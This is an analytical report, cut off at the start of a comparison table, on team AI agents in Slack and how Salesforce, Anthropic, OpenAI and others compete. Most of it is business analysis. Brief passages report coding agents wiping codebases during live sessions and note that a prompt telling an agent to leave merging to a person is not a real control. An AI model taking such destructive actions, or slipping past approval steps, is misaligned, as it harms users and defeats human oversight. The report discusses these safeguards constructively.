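When one person works with an agent in private, colleagues usually see only the result. Steigman and Bowman argue that by then it is too late for them to catch a wrong assumption or add something only they knew. Ryan Gavin, Slack's marketing chief, expects shared channels to reduce the work that developers finish and then undo because the team wanted something else (Dotson, 2026, *Salesforce introduces Slack Code to bring agentic team coding into the open*).

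Colleagues can also learn from each other's requests. At the launch event, Mario Rodriguez, GitHub's chief product officer, said he had seen a colleague's instruction to Copilot work well and then tried it himself. When someone works alone in a terminal, colleagues can't see the requests, and neither people nor agents can search the conversation later.

Seaman told reporters that "code is no longer the bottleneck", because agents can write it quickly and the scarce resources are now ideas and judgment. People outside engineering can supply those too. Jeff Wang, a president at Cognition, said that its sales staff report many of its bugs in Slack, where someone technical has an agent fix them. Seaman believes that many such reports used to get lost before anyone added them to a list of planned work.

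These are good reasons to make some work visible, especially when several departments care about the result. They are weaker for a difficult change that only two engineers understand, because an audience adds little. Slack does not expect code channels to replace terminals and code editors for that kind of work. If writing code is no longer the bottleneck, reviewing it may become one, because when a company lets every employee request changes, its engineers will have more changes to review.

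The evidence so far comes from the companies selling the products. Slack's only usage figure, published on launch day, is that over 70% of code channels open and close within a day, "from idea to merged PR". The figure apparently comes from its own staff's work, so it does not measure adoption by customers. It also doesn't show that the channels save time, since quick tasks would finish quickly in a thread too. As of early December 2026, Slack's product and developer pages did not state how many customers used Slack Code or how many channels they had opened, and its help page still described the feature as "rolling out gradually".

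Wang also told reporters that Cognition's merged pull requests had risen tenfold in a few months, while its headcount grew by about 40%. The pull request figure covers all of the company's use of Devin, not just code channels, and it doesn't measure whether the changes were worth making. At the launch event, Seaman acknowledged a wider lack of evidence, saying that "the room generally goes quiet" when he asks executives what measurable productivity their employees have gained from AI spending.

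### Noise, review and responsibility

TechRepublic warns that adding agents to team conversations could create more noise. Slack addresses this by moving the work out of the main channel and archiving it when it ends. That should help people who only want the result, but reviewers may have more places to check. Wang expects engineers to run "dozens of agents at a time". If each agent has its own code channel, reviewers will rely heavily on the status labels in the sidebar, and they could still approve something hastily to clear the list.

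Slack's executives argue that visibility guards against poor code because more people can spot a mistake, but this depends on what those people can judge. A marketer looking at a preview can tell whether the "Buy now" label is readable, but not whether the same change has broken the discount calculation or exposed customers' data. The Next Web objects that "a thumbs up in a busy channel is not a code review." A large audience may make review worse if everyone assumes that somebody else has read the diff.

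Salesforce's illustration contains an error that is easy to miss. In the written explanation of the "Buy now" bug, the button's background is pink in one paragraph and yellow in another, while the code beside it replaces one shade of purple with a darker one. The error is harmless in promotional artwork, but a colleague who read only the explanation would misunderstand what had changed.

Salesforce says that human sign-off "remains required" before agents push final changes to production. Steigman and Bowman write more loosely that high-stakes changes "can route to a person" for approval. The difference matters because coding agents have wiped codebases during live sessions, according to The Next Web, which cites Gizmodo.

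Companies can reliably restrict who merges a change by setting rules on the code host. GitHub's branch protection rules do this, and Anthropic confirms that they also apply to Claude. It warns that telling Claude to leave merging to a person is "an instruction Claude can lose track of, not a control". If the rules allow only engineers to merge, a product manager can approve the preview in Slack, but an engineer still has to merge the change.

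Even with a rule about merging, Slack leaves companies to decide who is responsible if the change goes wrong. The product manager asked for it, the agent wrote it, a designer liked the preview and an engineer approved the diff. The channel's history shows what each person said, but not who agreed to take responsibility for the result. One practical choice is the code owner, the engineer already responsible for that part of the codebase. In Cognition's demonstration, Devin tagged the code owner for review.

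That arrangement works only while a person has to approve each change. Wang told reporters that a person still does, but that "maybe in the next year" changes would go through automatically. A mistake would then reach customers unless automated tests or someone who happened to be watching the channel caught it.

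## Salesforce and Anthropic as supplier, host and competitor

Anthropic supplies the model behind Slackbot, and Salesforce owns Slack, where Anthropic sells Claude Tag. Each company also buys the other's software, Salesforce owns shares in Anthropic, and both sell AI agents to the same customers. If a company replaces Slackbot with Claude Tag, Salesforce may keep the Slack subscription, but Anthropic gets a customer that Salesforce wanted for its own agents.

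### Supplier, host and customer

In the Claudeforce announcement, Salesforce listed products besides Slackbot that use Claude by default, including Agentforce Coworker, an assistant in Salesforce's search bar. Companies that build their own agents on Agentforce can also choose Claude. Salesforce gets Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, and keeps the traffic inside a private section of the cloud that Salesforce manages. This matters to banks and hospitals with strict rules about where their data goes. In October 2025, Salesforce said Anthropic was the first model developer it had fully integrated in this way.

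As host, Salesforce decides which outside apps can work in Slack and on what terms. It also advertises Claude Tag, which Salesforce's *Claudeforce* page calls "an AI teammate for Slack that acts like a human coworker".

Each company is also the other's customer. Salesforce's engineers use Claude Code, and in August Salesforce promised to make it and Claude Enterprise available to all its developers. Anthropic manages its customer records in Salesforce and uses Slack for internal work. Neither arrangement is exclusive. According to Salesforce, OpenAI also uses Salesforce and Slack. In December, OpenAI announced that Salesforce would expand its use of ChatGPT and of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

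### Salesforce's stake in Anthropic

Salesforce first invested roughly $50 million in Anthropic in early 2023 and took part in every later funding round. Bloomberg valued the stake at about $5 billion in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s IPO filing means Salesforce’s early AI bet is about to become its most profitable investment*. Salesforce (2026) reported $7.8 billion in total strategic investments at the end of April, before Anthropic's latest funding round.

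That round valued Anthropic at $965 billion, so a $5 billion stake would be about 0.5% of the company. This is a rough estimate because Bloomberg reported the stake's value, not its percentage. The investment has paid off very well, but it gives Salesforce little reason to sacrifice its own products. If Claude Tag's success added $10 billion to Anthropic's value, Salesforce's share of the gain would be about $50 million, compared with its revenue of $11.63 billion in the quarter to the end of October.

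On 26 October, Anthropic publicly filed to list its shares, and it amended the filing on 2 November, according to the research firm Sacra. The amendment did not set a price range. A listing would give Salesforce's Anthropic shares a market price and should eventually make them easier to sell, so Salesforce could sell them and keep the commercial partnership.

### Employees question the promotion

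When Claude Tag launched, Fortune (2026) reported that it would challenge Slackbot, yet Salesforce promoted it on social media. Laura Bratton reported in The Information that this confused some Salesforce employees, because Slack already sold a similar assistant. Constantin (2026) relayed her report for The Next Web in *Salesforce employees are confused about why the company is promoting a competitor*, and wrote that some employees also saw a threat to Agentforce.

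Semjonova (2026) adds in *Claude Tag Raises a Bigger Question* that employees discussed the launch in their own Slack groups, and that some thought the two products hardly differed. Andrej Karpathy, who works at Anthropic, made matters worse by posting that Claude Tag was not a feature "like some crappy Slack bot". He later deleted the post. On LinkedIn, Gaurav Kheterpal, who sits on one of Salesforce's advisory boards, said he was both excited and confused.

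According to *Salesforce AI Co-opetition Explained* (Keenan, 2026), Slack's leaders replied that Claude Tag can access only the channels people add it to, while Slackbot can access the whole workspace. Many employees were unconvinced. The distinction is not quite accurate, because Claude can normally search public channels it has not joined, and Slackbot can access only what its user can.

Semjonova quotes Salesforce's public help agent as saying that the products work together as "integrated layers". According to the agent, people use Slackbot for everyday requests and tag Claude for "advanced AI", while Agentforce coordinates the work. Semjonova objects that Slackbot uses advanced AI too. Agentforce also doesn't need to coordinate the work, since Anthropic runs Claude Tag and a company can use it without Agentforce.

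The Information's report is good evidence that some employees were worried, but it doesn't show how many were or whether customers shared their concern. Salesforce's executives have presented the arrangement as an advantage. In February, Seaman told The AI Economy (2026) that Slack was the place "where humans and AI agents work together", and he welcomed Claude Tag in June. In the Claudeforce announcement, Benioff described the partnership as "the best of both worlds", and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said companies could use Claude with the customer information they had built up in Salesforce over decades. None of these statements addresses what happens to Salesforce if a customer prefers Claude Tag to Slackbot.

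### The argument that Salesforce is harming itself

The argument behind the employees' concern is that Claude Tag does much of what Slackbot and Agentforce do, and that companies won't pay twice for the same work. If they choose Claude Tag, Salesforce will have helped a competitor take its business.

Claude Tag overlaps heavily with Slackbot in searching, summarizing and drafting. It overlaps with Agentforce mainly when Agentforce agents serve a company's own staff. For example, a company could build an Agentforce agent to answer employees' questions about expenses, or connect the expenses system to Claude Tag and write some instructions. Claude Tag works only in Slack, so it can't replace an Agentforce agent that answers customers on a company's website.

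The claim about paying twice also applies more to Agentforce than to Slackbot. Slackbot comes with Slack's Business+ and Enterprise+ plans, so a customer that prefers Claude Tag can save money on Slackbot only by moving to a cheaper Slack plan and losing the other features of its current one. Salesforce earns part of its Agentforce revenue from usage, which a customer can reduce without cancelling anything.

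Employees who get used to asking @Claude may come to care more about keeping Claude than about keeping Slack. That would be a risk for Salesforce if Anthropic brought Claude Tag to Microsoft Teams, because customers could then leave Slack without losing Claude.

One reply to this argument is that outside agents give people more reason to stay in Slack. A company that wants Claude Tag currently has to use Slack, and every task someone gives Claude there adds a conversation to Slack's records. Slack encourages this in its rules for developers, where it asks those whose apps search its messages to offer something inside Slack as well. This reply will be weaker if Claude Tag becomes available elsewhere.

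Another reply is that customers want a choice. Agents from OpenAI, Perplexity and Atlassian already work in Slack. If Slack blocked Claude Tag, a company that has settled on Claude might move its work to another app rather than switch to Slackbot.

Keenan argues from this that Salesforce should promote competitors. In Keenan's view, no AI developer keeps a lead for long, so Salesforce should make sure that whichever agent wins runs in Slack and uses Salesforce's data. Keenan's firm discloses that it is a paid adviser to Salesforce, and Keenan says the article was written independently. Hosting the winning agent is worth less than selling it, but Keenan does not estimate how much less. Keenan also assumes that no company is strong enough to enforce boundaries between platforms, although Slack enforced one in 2025 by restricting other companies' use of its messages.

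Both companies' sales could also grow. Salesforce's revenue rose 13% in the quarter to October (Wheatley, *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter*, 2026). Its AI agents and features handled 7.2 billion tasks in that period, compared with 4 billion in an earlier one (EconoTimes, *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3*, 2026). These figures make it hard to argue that Claude Tag has already seriously hurt Salesforce. But they cover all of Salesforce's products, so they can't show whether Slackbot or Agentforce would have grown faster without Claude Tag.

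The argument therefore only weakly supports the prediction that Slack will lose money by hosting Claude, because Slack would also lose customers if it refused. The argument is stronger for the Agentforce agents that companies build for their own employees. Few customers have expanded their use of Agentforce, so Claude Tag could win that work first. *5 Biggest Channel Takeaways From Salesforce Dreamforce 2026* (Millward, 2026) cites a Morgan Stanley report that only a high single-digit percentage of customers had actively scaled up their use by September.

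### Slack's rules on message data

Salesforce's best protection against competing agents is its control over Slack's messages. An outside agent cannot answer "What did we decide about the budget?" unless Slack lets it read or search the conversation. Apps get this access through Slack's application programming interfaces (APIs), sets of requests a program can make for data or actions.

In May 2025, Slack tightened the terms for using its APIs. The changes applied immediately to new apps and from 30 June to existing ones, according to Slack's *API Terms of Service updates* (2025). Outside companies can now sell Slack apps only through the Slack Marketplace, where Slack reviews each app before listing it. National Law Review's *Salesforce Locks Down Slack Data* (2025) explains that the terms also prohibit bulk exports and long-term copies or indexes of messages.

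An index is a prepared list of what a collection contains, which makes searching it much faster. Many customers had relied on other companies' apps to build one from their Slack messages, often so that employees could search Slack together with other systems. Under the new terms, such an app has to query Slack for each search. A Salesforce spokesperson told CX Today that AI had raised "critical considerations around how customer data is handled". That is a fair concern, since an attacker could steal the data from another company's copy. The rule also weakens products that compete with Slack's own search.

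Slack also limited how quickly unlisted apps can read messages. The limit, described in Slack's *Secure Data Connectivity for the Modern AI Era* (2025), does not apply to apps that customers build for themselves. The table combines this limit with the current rules in Slack's *Using the Real-time Search API*.

| Kind of app | Reading a channel's history | Searching through the Real-time Search API |
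|---|---|---|
| Listed in the Slack Marketplace | At Slack's higher rate limits | Allowed |
| Distributed by an outside company but not listed | 15 messages per request, one request a minute | Not allowed |
| Built by a customer for its own use | Without the new limit | Allowed |

At the lower rate, an app would need more than 11 hours to read a channel with 10,000 messages. It could still read a short thread in a few minutes, but it would be of little use for answering questions about a company's past decisions.

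Slack's Real-time Search API lets agents search messages instead of copying them. When someone asks an agent a question, the agent sends a search to Slack, receives the matching messages and passes them to its model. Slack bars developers from storing the results, training models on them or collecting messages unrelated to a user's question. A search from a public channel returns only public messages, even if the person asking belongs to private channels. A search from a channel shared with another company returns only messages from that channel.

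Slack's MCP server is a second official route, mainly for AI products outside Slack. Slack developed it with Anthropic, which created the protocol. Once a person signs in, the AI product can search Slack or post there with that person's permissions. Both the server and the search API became widely available in February 2026, and Salesforce can change or withdraw either. The open protocol makes it easier to connect to Slack's data but doesn't require Slack to provide any.

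Slack relaxed some of the wording in October 2025. It clarified that the search API rules bind outside companies, not customers handling their own data, and added language on temporary caching, which means keeping data briefly to avoid requesting it again (Slack, 2025).

Tech Trenches' *Salesforce Locked Slack for Privacy, Then Opened It for a Partner* (2026) accuses Salesforce of banning outside models from Slack's data in the name of privacy and then letting Anthropic in. This overstates the change. Slack announced the search API on the same day as the new terms so that outside AI products could use its messages to answer questions, and Anthropic's earlier app was searching Slack long before June 2026. The criticism is more convincing as one about power, since Slack decides which companies get good access and competes with many of them.

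Anthropic keeps transcripts of Claude Tag sessions, including Slack messages, indefinitely by default, although Slack's terms prohibit outside apps from keeping long-term copies. A separate agreement may allow this, or Slack may treat messages sent to an agent differently from messages an app collects in bulk. Smaller competitors may not be allowed to do the same.

### What each company could do to the other

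Salesforce could badly hurt Claude Tag without banning it. If Slack applied its published rules after removing Claude from the Marketplace, Claude would lose search and could read only 15 messages a minute. Smaller steps would be to charge more for access, keep new features for Slackbot or make Slackbot easier to find. Customers might then conclude that Slackbot was better without realizing that Slack's decisions were part of the reason.

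Salesforce has shown no sign of planning any of this, and it would hurt the company. Anthropic supplies the default model for much of Salesforce's AI, and other developers would wonder whether they were next. Customers could also partly work around a ban, because Slack's limits on outside companies do not cover apps that customers build for themselves. A company with its own programmers could build a simple Slack app that sends questions to Claude, but it would have to recreate Claude Tag's sandboxes, access controls and routines.

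Anthropic has less direct power over Slackbot. It could raise the price of its models or give its own products the newest models first. Customers would have trouble noticing if Slackbot got new models later, since Slack does not publish which version of Claude powers it.

Salesforce could respond by changing models. Slackbot's search, ranking and permissions belong to Slack, which could keep them but would have to adjust and retest Slackbot's instructions for the new model. The new model would also have to meet the security requirements of Slack's government customers. The December agreement with OpenAI makes a switch more plausible, though it did not change Slackbot's model.

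Slackbot could therefore probably continue without Claude, but Claude Tag in its current form requires Slack. Anthropic as a company depends less on Slack, because it also sells Claude through its own apps and many other businesses. Semjonova cites figures showing that its annual revenue reached $47 billion this year, compared with $44.5 billion for Salesforce. Keenan describes a similar comparison as annualized, meaning projected from a shorter period, so Anthropic may not have earned that much in any 12 months. The comparison still suggests that Salesforce would not be negotiating with a small supplier.

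Keenan expects the current openness to last 12 to 18 months from mid-2026. After that, a clear leader among AI products may emerge and start closing its platform to others. Keenan cites Microsoft and SAP, a maker of business software, as companies already restricting outside AI. The timing is a guess, but Keenan's advice to avoid long contracts with any one AI interface makes sense even if it is wrong.

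### Claudeforce and AIforce

On 26 August 2026, Salesforce and Anthropic announced Claudeforce, which brings Salesforce's software into Claude. The first product, a plugin called Salesforce in Claude, has 37 ready-made skills for sales staff, such as preparing for a meeting or checking whether a deal is at risk.

AIforce connects Claude and other AI products to Salesforce. It gives AI agents access to a company's records and workflows through MCP servers, APIs and command-line tools. Salesforce calls it a "harness", meaning software that supplies a model with data and controls what the model can do.

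Suppose a seller asks Claude which deals might not close this month. Claude picks the relevant skill and requests the records through AIforce. Salesforce returns what the company's permissions allow, and Claude writes an answer or builds a dashboard. If the seller then asks for a 30% discount on one deal, Claude sends that change to Salesforce. If the company requires a manager to approve discounts over 20%, Salesforce applies that rule just as if the seller had entered the discount in Salesforce directly. An administrator sets up the connection once for the whole team.

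Claude interprets the request, while Salesforce keeps the records and enforces the rules. Benioff defended this division in the announcement, arguing that "probabilistic intelligence alone doesn't run a company". Some variation in a model's answers is acceptable when it writes a summary, but not when a discount rule has to be applied.

At Dreamforce in September, Salesforce presented AIforce as a way for people to work with Salesforce data without opening Salesforce itself. An agent can read hundreds of records at once, and developers can build their own apps and dashboards on top. Benioff shared his keynote with Amodei and with Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia.

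Use of the plugin was still limited. Millward cites a report by the investment bank TD Cowen that 40 customers were in a private pilot, with up to 1,000 in an open beta. The 1,000 may be the maximum number that can join the beta rather than the number using it.

### Whether the interface is moving to Claude

A salesperson who uses the plugin can check deals, update records and prepare for meetings in Claude without opening Salesforce's own screens. "Here, the UI is the AI," Benioff said of Claudeforce, acknowledging that the user interface moves to Claude.

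Team conversations are moving out of Slack to a lesser extent. Since January, people have been able to open Slack inside Claude, where they can search messages and edit a draft before sending it. Their colleagues still read the message in Slack. Salesforce described Claude as a place to explore ideas, and Slack as the place to discuss and act on them. Claude Tag and Slackbot work in the other direction, bringing Claude into Slack's interface.

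Salesforce has also made similar plugins for Microsoft's Copilot and, since 2 December, for ChatGPT, so Claude has no special position. Less than three months before the ChatGPT plugin arrived, OpenAI's Sam Altman had said at Dreamforce that such a link "would be great". The new agreement also lets employees add OpenAI's agents to Slack channels, so Anthropic now faces another competitor on the platform where it sells Claude Tag. Salesforce is moving its interface to whichever assistant a customer prefers, which makes it less dependent on Anthropic than Claudeforce alone would suggest.

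The financial risk for Salesforce is becoming a database that people rarely see. It sells much of its software by the seat, charging customers for each employee who uses it. Because the plugin follows the company's existing permissions, the people using it presumably still need Salesforce accounts. But if one agent could do the work of several sellers, a customer might buy fewer seats. Charging for the agent's use of Salesforce could make up for the lost seats if customers use it enough.

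Financial analysts disagree about how AI will affect Salesforce. TD Cowen expects AI interfaces to help customers get more out of the data they keep in Salesforce. Morgan Stanley warns that revenue from usage may not replace the revenue from lost seats. It also warns that AI products may come to understand a company's data well enough that they no longer need some of the structure Salesforce has built around it, which would weaken Salesforce's control as well as its sales. The investment firm KeyBanc asked whether Salesforce or Anthropic would make more money from Claudeforce.

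On 2 December, Salesforce forecast revenue growth of 8% to 10% for the current quarter, less than analysts had expected, and its shares fell more than 10% in after-hours trading. The forecast covers the whole company and includes a loss from exchange rates, so it is weak evidence about the effect of outside agents. Benioff told analysts that seats were "durable" and that customers were signing longer contracts. Longer contracts protect Salesforce's revenue, but they also delay evidence of whether customers need fewer seats. If a customer signed for three years in 2026 and then found that with Claude it needed only half as many seats, Salesforce might not see the loss until 2029.

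## OpenAI's workspace agents and other rivals

A company's employees build OpenAI's workspace agents themselves, usually one for each repeated job, and share them with colleagues in ChatGPT or Slack. Claude Tag instead gives every channel the same general agent, and administrators vary what it can access. The two companies' offerings have differed less since September 2026, when OpenAI also released a general assistant for Slack and Microsoft Teams.

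### From custom GPTs to workspace agents

OpenAI launched workspace agents on 22 April 2026 as "an evolution of GPTs". A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT set up with particular instructions and files, for example to answer questions from a staff handbook. According to OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026), the new agents can also write and run code, work in connected apps and keep working after the user has left. They run in the cloud on OpenAI's Codex, much as Claude Tag runs on the engine behind Claude Code.

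The announcement describes several agents that OpenAI's own teams had built. One checks employees' software requests against a list of approved tools and files a ticket if the IT department needs to act. Another collects product feedback from Slack, support channels and public forums, and turns it into a ranked list of tickets. OpenAI's illustration shows this agent, named Sola, answering a colleague's question in Slack.

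OpenAI made workspace agents generally available on its Business, Enterprise and Edu plans on 22 May, ending their research preview. Six days later, it let builders choose the GPT-5.5 model and set how much reasoning an agent does. It also let administrators decide which roles may publish agents to the whole company.

It is less clear whether workspace agents are still the main successor to custom GPTs. In April, OpenAI promised an easy way to convert custom GPTs into workspace agents. On 26 October, it stopped affected Enterprise customers from creating custom GPTs, and its *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* direct them to Plugin Creator for new reusable workflows. A plugin packages skills and app connections for use within ChatGPT. OpenAI has not announced an end to workspace agents in its guide to them, but a company about to build dozens would do well to ask whether OpenAI plans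 to develop agents or plugins.

### Building and sharing an agent

To build an agent, an employee opens the Agents page in ChatGPT and describes the job or starts from a template. ChatGPT drafts a plan for the employee to correct. The employee then connects apps, adds skills and reference files, and tests the agent on a sample request before creating it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* lists limits of 512 MB per file and 10 GB per agent, and warns that large collections can slow an agent or stop it from running.

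None of this requires programming. OpenAI quotes Rippling, which makes personnel software, as saying that one of its sales consultants built a deal-research agent without an engineering team. OpenAI chose this example for its launch, so it shows that employees can do this but not how often they succeed.

The builder can keep the agent private, share it by link or list it in the company's directory. Each agent has an owner, who can let individuals or groups chat with or edit it. Anyone who can chat with the agent can also see its instructions and tools. Editors work on one shared draft, and if two people change it at once, the slower one gets a conflict warning. Editors can also go back to an earlier version.

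This gives a company more control over how an agent behaves than Claude Tag does by default, since most members of a channel can change Claude's standing instructions there. It also makes small corrections slower, because someone who notices a mistake in a shared agent's instructions has to find an editor.

People can start an agent by typing a request in ChatGPT or Slack, or set it to run on a schedule. Another program can also start it through an API. For example, a support system could call an agent whenever a customer files a certain kind of complaint.

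### Workspace agents in Slack

Companies add workspace agents to Slack through the ChatGPT Agents app. Each agent gets its own handle, the name people type after @, and its owner chooses the channels where it works. Slack treats the handle as a user group, a feature normally used to notify several people at once. Setup can therefore fail if the company does not let ordinary members create user groups.

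For each channel, the owner decides whether the agent answers only when someone mentions it or also responds to other messages. An agent set to answer only mentions can still follow up on relevant replies in a thread it has joined. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agents App in Slack* describes the broader setting as covering "all relevant messages", while OpenAI's main guide describes it as covering every message. A quiet channel is a good place to try the broader setting first.

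With many agents in one workspace, employees have to know which one to ask. Agentforce had the same problem, and Salesforce addressed it by having Slackbot find the right agent. Claude Tag users have only one name to remember, but they cannot tell from it what Claude can do in a particular channel.

### Whose account a workspace agent uses

OpenAI lets the builder choose how the agent gets access to each app. With an end-user account, everyone who runs the agent signs in with their own login. With an agent-owned account, the agent uses one shared connection for everybody.

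In Slack, however, OpenAI allows only shared connections. Suppose a company builds an agent that answers questions about its checkout code. In ChatGPT, the builder could require each person to use their own GitHub login, so Sam from marketing, who has no access to the code, would get nothing. If the builder adds the agent to the Slack channel #launch-week, it has to use a shared GitHub account, and Sam can ask it how discounts are calculated. OpenAI and Anthropic both chose shared accounts for agents that take requests from a whole channel, which supports Anthropic's argument that one person's permissions do not suit such agents.

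The two companies give different people control over the shared access. An administrator attaches accounts to channels for Claude Tag, while the builder of a workspace agent connects its accounts, if an administrator has given the builder's role permission to publish agents of this kind. An employee could therefore connect a personal Google Drive account and let colleagues read files through it. OpenAI repeatedly warns against this and recommends a service account with only the access the job needs. While an agent is active in Slack, only its owner can add or change its apps.

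OpenAI's Slack guide also says that people can search only the Slack messages and files they already have access to. That assurance does not cover a database or document store that the agent reaches through a shared connection.

### Approvals and constraints

By default, a workspace agent asks for approval before it sends an email, edits a spreadsheet or changes anything else in a connected app. The builder can switch this off entirely or only for certain actions. OpenAI's guide does not specify who may approve an action when several people use the agent in Slack, or how long a scheduled run waits for an answer.

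Builders can also describe a constraint in plain language, and ChatGPT turns it into a rule for them to review. For example, a rule might let an agent email only addresses at the company's domain. Constraints limit what the agent may request, but not what the app returns. In OpenAI's example, a rule stops an agent from searching email for the word "confidential", but a permitted search can still return a message containing it. A constraint on sending is therefore better protection than a constraint on searching, because it applies directly to the harmful act.

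### Memory

OpenAI has not fully explained how memory works in its workspace agents. At launch, it said the agents remember what they have learned and improve as teams correct them. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches workspace agents* also reported that they have persistent memory. The current guide has a heading that mentions "files and memory", but the text under it covers only files. Customers can't tell from the guide what an agent saves by itself, who can read or delete what it saves, or whether something learned in one channel can appear in another.

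Anthropic explains these points for Claude Tag. A company that needs to know them for a workspace agent would have to test the agent, perhaps by repeating Pluto Security's experiment with a harmless made-up fact.

### One weekly report, built both ways

OpenAI's launch examples include a Weekly Metrics Reporter, which collects data every Friday, draws charts, writes a summary and shares the result. Suppose Jordan wants such a report on new customers, sales and support requests.

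With OpenAI's product, Jordan describes the report in ChatGPT and corrects the draft plan. The company's data team supplies a service account with read-only access to the relevant tables. Jordan adds a skill that defines a new customer as one who has paid, which excludes free trials. After testing the agent on last week's figures, Jordan gives it the handle @metrics, adds it to the sales and finance channels, and schedules it for Friday morning.

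If the agent also has to copy the totals into a spreadsheet, by default it will ask for approval, and there may be nobody around to give it. Jordan could turn off approval for that one action and, if the spreadsheet app supports constraints, limit the agent to that file.

With Claude Tag, an administrator connects the same read-only account to the sales channel. Jordan then asks @Claude there to post the report every Friday at 9 am London time. Claude creates a routine, runs the queries in its sandbox and posts the charts. For people in the finance channel to ask Claude about the figures, that channel needs its own database connection.

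Now suppose Sam wants the new customers broken down by country. Sam can ask either agent, provided the data is there. If Sam wants the breakdown every week, Claude can change the routine at once, while with @metrics Sam needs someone who can edit the agent. Claude's way is quicker, but Sam might also change what counts as a new customer without realizing that the finance department relies on the old definition.

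The workspace agent suits this report better once its format has settled, because two departments get figures based on the same instructions and Jordan is clearly responsible for them. A company can get closer to this with Claude by attaching the definition to the whole workspace and restricting who can edit instructions, but it has to set that up deliberately.

Claude Tag suits work that nobody could have described in advance, such as Jordan's question about the launch. Building an agent for a question that matters for one afternoon would take longer than answering it. A team can also begin with a Claude routine while working out what the report should contain, then build a dedicated agent if other departments start to depend on it.

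With either design, the agent can misread a table or omit late orders, and the mistake will not be visible in a neat chart. Someone should compare the first few reports with figures the company already trusts.

### @ChatGPT, a closer match for Claude Tag

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI released @ChatGPT, a general assistant for Slack and Microsoft Teams. Digital Matters' *ChatGPT Enterprise Admin Checklist* (2026) says Business and Enterprise customers can use it once an administrator installs it. People can tag it in a channel without building anything first, and everyone in the conversation can see its replies. It can also write code in a cloud environment, according to Slack's *ChatGPT* app marketplace listing.

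@ChatGPT also resembles Claude Tag in how it gets access. It has its own service account and uses connections that an administrator has set up, so whether it can open a document doesn't depend on whether an employee can. If a task needs something from the employee's own apps, @ChatGPT asks for permission, which the employee can extend for a week in Slack. Colleagues can't use that employee's connection through @ChatGPT. Anthropic had announced much the same feature for Claude Tag five days earlier.

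The two assistants still differ in several ways. OpenAI's *Using @ChatGPT in Slack and Microsoft Teams* states that @ChatGPT had no memory at launch, so teams had to repeat their preferences or have an administrator add them to the instructions. According to Slack's listing, people need to mention @ChatGPT again for each new request in a thread, whereas Claude reads replies while it is working. @ChatGPT does not respond to guests or work in channels shared with another company. Claude can serve guests if an administrator allows it.

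Unlike Claude, @ChatGPT also does not automatically switch to the sender's account in direct messages. Administrators can limit the channels where people may start conversations with @ChatGPT, but OpenAI says these limits do not apply to direct messages. If the company has connected @ChatGPT to its checkout code and allowed it only in the engineers' channel, Sam might still be able to ask it about the code in a direct message. Administrators should test this before relying on channel limits to restrict access.

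OpenAI is ahead in Teams, since a company that uses Slack in one division and Teams in another can offer @ChatGPT in both.

OpenAI now has both kinds of shared agent in Slack, a general one and any number of specialized ones, so the choice between OpenAI and Anthropic no longer depends on which design a company prefers. It depends more on details such as memory, control over each channel's access, and where the company's employees already chat.

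### OpenAI's personal agents

OpenAI also introduced dots, agents that work continuously for one person, on the same day as @ChatGPT. Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser, and its user can continue the same conversation with it across ChatGPT, Slack and Teams, according to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*. When a dot looks for useful things to do unasked, it uses read-only tools. Users can write rules that block certain actions or make the dot ask first.

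Dots were off by default for Enterprise customers at launch. By 2 December they were on by default, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, which also announced them for the cheaper Plus plan. Administrators who left the original setting alone may want to check it again.

A dot competes more with Slackbot than with Claude Tag, because dots and Slackbot are both personal agents. Slackbot has the advantage in searching Slack. A dot can take on work outside the company's software, such as ordering dinner for someone who is working late, though in OpenAI's demonstration it waited for approval before placing the order.

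People can also connect their own Slack accounts to ChatGPT and search their messages there. OpenAI's *Using Slack in ChatGPT* describes tasks that start when a new message appears in a channel. These tasks can watch only channels that the person can read and that @ChatGPT has joined. A colleague who is sent a shared task gets the instructions but has to use their own Slack account.

### Microsoft and Google

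Microsoft and Google sell AI agents and also own the chat apps where many of their customers would use them, Teams and Google Chat. Like Salesforce, they control both an assistant and the app it works in. Anthropic has no workplace chat app of its own.

OpenAI has tried to build shared spaces inside ChatGPT, with mixed results. In July 2026 it stopped people from creating new group chats there, according to its *ChatGPT Business* release notes. In September it launched ChatGPT Space. *ChatGPT Space is a shared hub for work projects* (Holt, 2026) reported the launch and said that ChatGPT was also coming to Slack and Teams.

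Microsoft's main assistant is Copilot, which works across Word, Outlook, Teams and its other office software. In September 2025, Microsoft announced agents for individual Teams channels. A channel agent answers questions using that channel's conversations and meetings, and can write a status report on a project. Like Claude Tag, it is shared by colleagues in the channel. But Microsoft presented its agent mainly as an expert on the channel, while Anthropic presents Claude as a worker that can also query a database or fix code.

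These agents work in Teams, so they don't help a company that has settled on Slack. For a company that already pays for Microsoft 365 Copilot, they may be the easiest option, because its meetings, files and chats are already in Microsoft's systems. Microsoft is also an Anthropic customer and has offered Claude models in parts of Copilot since September 2025, so Anthropic supplies a rival there, as it does in Slack.

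Google's Workspace Studio, released in December 2025, is closer to OpenAI's workspace agents. An employee describes a repeated job, such as flagging emails that need an answer, and Google's Gemini model helps build an agent for it. The agents can work across Gmail, Drive and Google Chat. Google also has an agent in Slack's marketplace, so some of its AI is available to Slack customers, unlike Microsoft's channel agents.

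### Devin and Glean

Cognition's Devin competes directly with Claude Tag in fixing bugs reported in Slack. Devin is of little use for summarizing a budget discussion, so a company that chooses it will probably want another assistant for office work.

Glean competes to answer employees' questions using company knowledge. It connects to a customer's document stores, ticket systems and chat apps, and draws on material the person asking is allowed to see. Employees can use it from Slack or Glean's own app. Glean has no reason to favor Salesforce's data over Google's or Microsoft's, which is useful to a company that buys software from all three.

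That independence also leaves Glean vulnerable to decisions by the companies whose data it searches. Glean usually indexes a customer's systems in advance, but Slack's 2025 terms no longer allow this for messages. Glean can still search Slack through the approved route, but it can no longer choose how to combine Slack messages with other sources.

### The main products compared

The table describes Claude Tag, Slackbot and OpenAI's workspace agents as of early December 2026. The Microsoft column is based on the company's 2025 announcement, so some details may have changed. A dash marks an unconfirmed point.

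| | Claude Tag | Slackbot | OpenAI's workspace agents | Microsoft's channel agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
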